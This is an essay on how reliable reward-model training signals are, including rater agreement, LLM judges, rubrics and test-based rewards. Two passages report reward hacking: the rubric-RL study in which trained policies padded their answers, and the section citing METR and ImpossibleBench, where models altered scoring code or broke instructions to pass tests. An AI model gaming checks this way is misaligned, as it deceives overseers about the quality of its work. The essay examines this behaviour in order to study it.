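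The largest collections of human comparisons are among the least documented. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that people made over a million comparisons in weekly batches under Meta's guidelines. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) complain that Meta disclosed little else about these comparisons, and no more about the data for Llama 3.

### What Nvidia disclosed about three datasets

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are unusually well documented. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 people in the United States, hired through the contractor Scale AI, rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people rated each response, and two more did so if the first three differed widely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons, in which raters had to say which response was better and by how much, with no option for a tie.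 HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience. They could search the internet but not consult a language model.

All three papers include the instructions given to raters, but none states the raters' rate of pay in its main account of the data collection. They measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect.

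| Dataset | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness marks | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | – | 0.890 |

Some of the improvement in HelpSteer2 came from better annotation practices. The team clarified how the instructions applied to awkward cases, and the contractor had people review every annotation at least twice. But the contractor also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and the team and the contractor together discarded about half of all annotations.

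In HelpSteer2-Preference, the whole rise came from discarding labels. The paper kept the three closest judgments for each pair and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. Negative scores favour the first response. If four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. The paper then dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero.

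Removing dissenting judgments raises agreement no matter how good the raters are, so 0.489 is a better guide to how well two raters would agree about a new pair.

The choice of contractor may matter too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear preferences, while raters from another company, Translated, more often saw little difference between responses. The two groups judged different prompts, which could explain the gap, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their raters differently.

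### What 75% agreement implies

Suppose two raters choose the same response in 75% of pairs. Suppose also that every pair has a correct answer, that each rater finds it with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.75,

which gives a = 0.854. Even a perfect reward model would match one rater's labels only 85.4% of the time. A model that is right with probability q, and whose errors are independent of the rater's, would match them with probability

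qa + (1 − q)(1 − a).

A score of 80% then means that the model's accuracy, q, is 0.92, so the model is more accurate than the raters even though its score looks mediocre. Another rater tested the same way would score 75%. A score of 90% would be suspicious, because a model could reach it only by sharing some of the rater's errors.

The answer is different for other kinds of noise. If everyone gets the same half of the pairs right and guesses at random on the rest, two raters again agree 75% of the time. But now no model's expected score can be above 75%, so a score of 80% would be due to luck.

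Or suppose that the wrong response looks better in 10% of pairs, and that raters pick the better-looking response 85.4% of the time, whether or not it is correct. Two raters would still agree on 75% of pairs. A model that always picked the better-looking response would score 85.4%, while a model that was always correct would score 78.3%. A model scoring 80% could therefore be worse than one scoring 78%.

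We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which of these descriptions is right, and many datasets don't have one. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that several well-known datasets, including HH-RLHF, have only one human label per item.

### Disagreements about taste

All three calculations assume that one response in each pair is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs where raters preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and 24% of HelpSteer2 after they restored the contested items its builders had removed. They then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

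| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Two careful raters could easily disagree about which answer is better. The percentages are rough, because three of the researchers agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6) when they labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 new pairs from each dataset. Many pairs also differ in length, so length doesn't always explain why the raters disagreed.

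Ordinary reward models' scores barely reflect these splits. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the better response 1.57 points higher on average when raters agreed. The gap was still 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained on these scores would therefore learn to favor one side's choice almost as strongly as if the raters had agreed.

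Zhang and colleagues instead trained on every rater's label and had the model predict a distribution of scores for each response. They then measured how often the model rated a pair the raters disagreed on as more contested than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5, and their method beat standard reward models by 0.16. The diffusion-based reward model of 2026 also predicts a distribution. Neither method determines how a policy should handle a contested request, for example by asking the user what they want or by following the majority.

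LLM judges also kept picking a winner when people disagreed about which response was better, and they marked down chatbots that asked for clarification or refused an unsafe request. Zhang and colleagues propose finding prompts that people disagree on and removing them from benchmarks that use LLM judges.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Disagreement between raters is worth modelling only if each rater has a stable view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that raters always do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and answer differently a few months later.

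The team looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical items, each pair scored by a single person, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. Some of this variation may not reflect confusion, since a score can depend on what else the rater has just read.

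Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, and dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't establish that the consistent raters were better, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether dropping inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

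### How split votes flatter an automatic judge

Elangovan and colleagues show why a judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other may still be unfit to replace them. In one of their datasets, five people had decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, label the same items. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

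| Items | Share of the data | People with each other | Claude with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, Claude seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with each other. But this advantage comes from the items that divided them, and Claude does worse on the clear ones. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, while a coin toss always matches one of them. So the more such questions a test contains, the higher the coin's agreement with people is relative to their agreement with each other.

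The second row is somewhat unfair to Claude, because the researchers selected those items for perfect human agreement. A sixth person would probably have missed some of them too. The split is still useful, because an error on a question that nobody found difficult is more worrying than one on a question that divided people. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in people's preferences between chatbots, though with only 36 to 52 comparisons per pair.

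### Three definitions of fluency

Chehbouni and colleagues object more fundamentally that the human ratings used to validate LLM judges rest on criteria NLG researchers never settled, such as fluency. Papers on LLM judges have added further inconsistencies. Their example is SummEval, a set of 1,600 rated summaries often used to validate judges. In three papers, researchers asked language models to judge the fluency of SummEval summaries.

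| Instructions | Meaning of fluency | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, for people | Well-written, grammatical sentences | 1 to 5, with five summaries side by side |
| First paper | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | 1 to 3 |
| Second paper | SummEval's definition, with "disfluency" as the lowest mark | 1 to 5 and 1 to 100 |
| Third paper | None | A choice between two summaries, or 1 to 10 |

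A summary with perfect grammar and several misspelt names could reasonably get full marks under the original instructions but lose a mark under the first paper's. If the two judges correlated differently with the human ratings, nobody could tell whether the model or the question caused the difference. Language models may also ignore the definition they are given. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which judges used their own idea of a criterion instead, or confused fluency with relevance.

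The example shows that practice is inconsistent, but not that the inconsistency changed any result. Testing that would require giving one model all three sets of instructions and comparing the scores. But there is other evidence that fluency is a weak point. Yang and colleagues found that LLM judges tracked human ratings of overall quality but agreed poorly with them on narrower criteria such as fluency. They also found that 46% of NLG papers in 2025 used an LLM judge, while only 16% checked one against human judgments.

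SummEval also shows how much human ratings can depend on who gives them. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same summaries under the same instructions. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a language model score them too. Averaged over four qualities, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings hardly depended on which system had written a summary, and the experts' ratings didn't predict them either.

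Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, but it may have been a filing error like those ReproHum found. If somebody had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other but with nobody else. Whatever the cause, high agreement within a panel didn't mean that its ratings distinguished good summarisers from bad ones.

### When may a language model replace a rater?

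In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) accept that researchers will use language models as raters, and propose a test to decide when this is justified. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the language model agrees more closely with the other raters. If the person chose response A while the model and the other two raters chose B, the model succeeds on that item. Equal agreement counts as a success for both. The researcher then compares the two success rates, adding 10 percentage points to the model's rate when the raters are crowdworkers and 20 when they are experts, because the model is cheaper. The researcher repeats this for every rater, correcting for multiple tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half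 of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. At least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, the one most like reward-model training data. In MT-Bench, experts chose between chatbot conversations and agreed with each other 66% of the time. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for factual consistency and, again, fluency.

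Most preference datasets can't meet the test's requirements, because different people label different pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this obstacle by repeatedly drawing three human labels for each item, replacing one with the model's label, and checking whether agreement falls. By default, it tolerates a 10% increase in disagreement. On MultiPref, human agreement was 0.28. Disagreement was therefore 0.72, so agreement could drop by 0.072, to about 0.21. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels raised agreement to 0.33.

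Across 20 datasets, language models passed the test in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result from up to five kinds of prompt. The second figure is inflated because each extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass by luck. The test did well on a set of images with known labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

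Unlike a correlation, both tests give researchers a clear decision for a particular task. But both treat the human panel as the standard, so they can't detect mistakes the panel shares. A model might also pass against SummEval's experts and fail against its crowdworkers. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that agreed with a large group of raters usually passed, while one that agreed with a small group rarely did. Where the views of minorities matter, they suggest running the test separately for each group.

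### Which repairs suit preference data

HEDS, the datasheet that Belz and Thomson designed for human evaluations, would work almost unchanged for the human judgments behind reward models. A team fills it in once per collection, so documenting a million labels takes no more work than documenting a thousand. The HelpSteer papers already contain much of the information it requires. The obstacle is companies' unwillingness to publish.

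Clear criteria also take little extra work, and they probably account for some of HelpSteer2's early improvement. In *Value Imprint* (2024), after several rounds of discussing the categories, five researchers reached an agreement of 0.85 when sorting HH-RLHF items by the human values expressed in them. That task is easier to define than rating helpfulness, which Ghafouri and colleagues note one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Choosing one meaning in the guidelines will raise agreement but may hide a difference that matters to users, so criteria are better suited to judging accuracy than tone.

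Training raters costs far more. HelpSteer3-Preference shows that a large company can recruit specialists for about 22,000 pairs, but recruiting them for millions would be very expensive. Specialists make more sense for benchmarks and for subjects where errors are hard to spot. Elsewhere, giving people more time may help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who agreed were more likely to have reread the responses, though this may only mean that careful people do both. Professional raters may also stop resembling ordinary users. Lambert lists as an open question whether labelling all day changes what a person prefers.

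Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plan before collecting data, suits benchmarks well. Researchers would decide in advance which labels to discard, a choice that nearly doubled the reported agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference. Preregistration suits training data less well, because developers keep revising their instructions as their models improve. They could still report agreement before and after filtering, as that paper did.

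Releasing each rater's labels, under an anonymous code, may bring the most benefit for the least effort, because the labels already exist and averaging them destroys information that nobody can recover. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 only because its creators agreed to release the individual labels, and Narayanan's comparison depended on SummEval keeping its two panels' ratings separate. Narayanan checked 13 datasets used to validate judges and found few that would allow the same analysis.

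Anyone planning the sample size has to choose between more pairs and more raters per pair. Under the first noise model above, one rater is right 85% of the time, a majority of three 94%, and a majority of five 97.5%. Five raters for each of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts would mean about 9,300 judgments, which is affordable. Five for each of Llama 2's million comparisons would mean four million extra labels. For training data, having a second person label a random sample would be enough, and about 800 pairs would measure an agreement rate of 75% to within three points.

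No team seems to have published a full repeat of a preference collection, with new raters and the original instructions. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the comparisons correlated at 0.90 with the differences between the earlier helpfulness ratings, but the same people gave both in the same task, so this was not a repeat. The repeated scores in PRISM come closer, although they test individual raters rather than the whole procedure. A small repeat would be practical. If a second contractor labelled the same 800 pairs, the developer could compare agreement within each group of raters with agreement between the two groups.

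## Do the lessons hold when rewards come from rubrics or programs?

The reward models discussed so far learn one overall score from people's preferences. Much recent training supplements or replaces that score with rubrics, reasoning reward models or program checks.

A rubric is a list of written criteria that a language model marks one at a time. For a question about treating a small burn, a rubric might give 6 points for advising cool running water, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 1 for suggesting a dressing. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a common formula for the reward:

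score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

Here w is a criterion's weight, and a is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that mentions the water and the dressing scores 0.7.

A reasoning reward model writes an analysis before it scores. For example, it might write that the third line of a proof divides by zero, then give the proof a lower score. A program check, also called a verifiable reward, compares a mathematical answer with the known correct answer or runs code against tests.

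Leading developers use all of these kinds of reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 learned mathematics and programming from program checks, DeepSeekMath-V2 used a model that examines proofs, and Kimi K2 learned partly from explicit criteria. According to Gehrmann, Google credits both rubric-based scoring and learned reward models with an important part in training Gemini 2.5. Developers rarely disclose how much they use each kind, so these examples can't show which is most common.

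### Choosing and weighting the criteria

With the weights above, an answer that gives only the advice about water scores 0.6, and one that gives only the other two pieces of advice scores 0.4. With equal weights, they score 0.33 and 0.67, so the second answer wins. Someone must therefore decide how much each criterion counts. Rubrics also bring back the separate quality criteria of NLG, where "fluency" had 15 meanings. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric marks, an overall score and program checks, but states that it did not systematically study different weighting rules.

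The choice of criteria can greatly affect how accurately a model judges responses. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses, and in many of them the worse response looks better. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better response in 56.4% of pairs with no rubric, 58.0% with a rubric it wrote itself and 85.3% with the experts' rubric. Written reasoning did not make up for a lack of good criteria. RM-R1, a reward model that writes long analyses, picked the better response in only 44.6% of pairs.

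In one pair, the user asked for code to convert every possible SQL query into another format, which isn't realistic. The experts' rubric required the response to admit this. The model's own rubric required particular software libraries and favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle every case.

The researchers chose difficult pairs, so the experts' advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. A bad rubric can also make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%.

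### Consistent marks can still be wrong

Language models can mark a fixed rubric consistently. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a model marked 510 rubric items five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with people on 89.3% of 664 items, though the people were two of the paper's authors.

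Medical criteria are harder to mark. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, includes 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the verdicts were "met", two people giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians' agreement was only moderately better than chance, with a kappa of roughly 0.4.

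Differences between physicians explained little of the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark designers could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by supplying the missing information, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

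Clearer criteria may not help much either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models score texts and identified the criteria on which the models disagreed most. One of the five then rewrote those criteria. On SummEval's summaries, the models' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On medical and dialogue data, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

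### Do rubric scores predict expert judgment?

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rubric scoring against pairwise comparison on 30 legal tasks. They told a language model to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. Practising lawyers then either marked the answers against an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each pair. The pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubric scoring, and took less than half the time.

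Those correlations pool many lawyers' judgments, which magnifies the difference. A single comparison favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. The better answers also tended to be longer. The researchers ran an extra experiment that reversed which answer was longer, and estimated from it that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the comparisons would be right about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the rubrics. But length may be part of quality in legal work, where a good answer often has to cover unusual cases.

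*FrontierFinance* (2026), a study of financial tasks, was more favourable to rubrics. Giving a language model the rubric raised the correlation between its marks and the experts' from 0.204 to 0.627. But the experts had used the rubric too, and someone without financial expertise had written the prompt the model received when it had no rubric. The result is better evidence that the model could apply the experts' criteria than that those criteria identify good financial work.

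Comparing rubric marks with outcomes would be a stronger test than checking whether markers agree, since markers can agree on a criterion that doesn't track the outcome. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric marks with business conversion rates. Some criteria tracked conversion closely and others hardly at all, and including the uninformative ones weakened the combined score.

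### Training on a rubric

Rubrics are also open to overoptimisation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong language model to mark the rubric. Three more capable models checked the marks. With the weak marker, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong marker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak marker often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, or implied a claim without stating it.

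Better marking could not fix flaws in the rubric. On medical questions, the three judges compared the policy trained with the strong marker against the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, so the reward did little to discourage mistakes or padding.

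All the judges were language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, so the figures are uncertain. But the pattern resembles the one with ROUGE, when summaries became less readable as their scores rose. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this problem every 20 training steps by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger model from another family.

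### AutoMetrics learns the weights from feedback

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's feedback to decide which criteria matter. It writes 17 candidate LLM judges for a task and adds existing metrics from a collection of 48 that includes reward models. It then keeps five or fewer and combines them into one score.

The system puts all the metrics on the same scale and weights each in proportion to its correlation with people's ratings. Correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 would give weights in the ratio 4:3:0. A metric uncorrelated with the ratings therefore has no effect, but two nearly identical metrics can count the same quality twice.

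AutoMetrics improved little with more than about 80 feedback points. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, it had the highest average correlation with human feedback on all five tasks, but the correlations were low. For product descriptions, its rank correlation was 0.382, against 0.272 for an ordinary LLM judge. For predicting which code suggestions programmers accepted, it was 0.145, barely above the best existing metric's 0.138.

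Ryan and colleagues also tested AutoMetrics as a replacement for a verifiable reward. They used each to improve an airline-service agent's instructions, without retraining its language model. The original agent succeeded on 60% of 25 test tasks. Success rose to 68% with the verifiable reward and 72% with AutoMetrics. The last two results differ by only one task, so they support the claim that AutoMetrics worked about as well as the verifiable reward, but not that it worked better.

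In that experiment, AutoMetrics learned from program-check results on 25 training tasks, each attempted eight times, instead of from human ratings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a metric learned from fewer than 100 human opinions is a safe reward for reinforcement learning, which would optimize much harder against the metric and be more likely to exploit its errors.

### Passing the tests with the wrong program

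A programmatic check needs no human rater, and confident prose doesn't affect its result, but the check can still be invalid. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a program with those three sorted lists hard-coded will pass. A check can also reject a correct mathematical answer because the answer is written in an unexpected form.

Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones. If a model solves half its tasks, about 9% of its passing programs are wrong, but if it solves only 2%, about 83% of its passing programs are wrong. The same tests are therefore much less trustworthy on hard problems, and training can teach the model to write more of the wrong programs that pass.

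In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that frontier models sometimes raised their scores by exploiting the tests or altering the scoring code. Later that year, *ImpossibleBench* measured this behaviour with programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. Some leading models did so often. Both results predate the current models, but the weakness in the tests does not depend on a particular model. Developers can look for this weakness by running hidden tests and having people inspect programs that passed.

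Checking only the final answer can also ignore useful information. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that rewards based on a rubric of reasoning errors produced a better mathematics model than rewards based on an answer check. This may be because an answer check can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky result.

### Objections to treating reward models as metrics

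Developers write different standards for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, updated in October 2026. One company may want its chatbot to explain a drug dose, while another may want its own to refer the user to a pharmacist. Because of such differences, Gehrmann doubts that a general benchmark can compare reward models.

This is a strong argument against a single public ranking, especially for refusals and tone. But developers can test whether a reward model applies their own standards, and a false date is an error under any of them. A public benchmark could also include a written policy with each prompt and test whether the reward model follows it. This would work best if developers published detailed policies, and Gehrmann calls for them to be transparent about what they consider offensive or undesirable.

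Policies may also become better than the people who judge them. Gehrmann points out that existing metrics and reward models often outperform non-expert raters. Even experts may not provide a clear standard. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with physicians' HealthBench verdicts slightly more than physicians agreed with each other (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement). These figures don't show who is right when the model and a physician disagree.

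NLG researchers faced a similar problem when some readers preferred SumTime's forecasts to the human-written ones, but they could still measure what readers did with a text. Reward-model researchers can likewise use real outcomes, computer-checked proofs and answers with planted errors, none of which requires a rater who could have produced the answer. For career advice or public policy, though, outcomes may take years to appear and have many causes, so a claim that a reward model judges better than people would be very hard to verify.

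Safety is a harder case because it can depend on rare failures. Suppose a reward model favours a dangerous answer on one prompt in 10,000. A random sample of 450 prompts has only about a 4% chance of including such a prompt. If a test of n random prompts finds no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts. A training run with a million prompts would include about 100 such prompts and could reinforce the dangerous behaviour each time.

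Challenge sets and separate scores for each category help developers detect failures they already suspect. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 58% on RubricBench with its own rubrics but picked the better response in only 25.3% of safety pairs. Safety made up 7% of the benchmark, so raising that result to the 91.3% achieved with expert rubrics would have added less than five points to the average. But challenge sets cover only the failures their creators thought to include and can't show how often those failures occur in use. Developers therefore also need to test the trained policy directly and monitor it after release.
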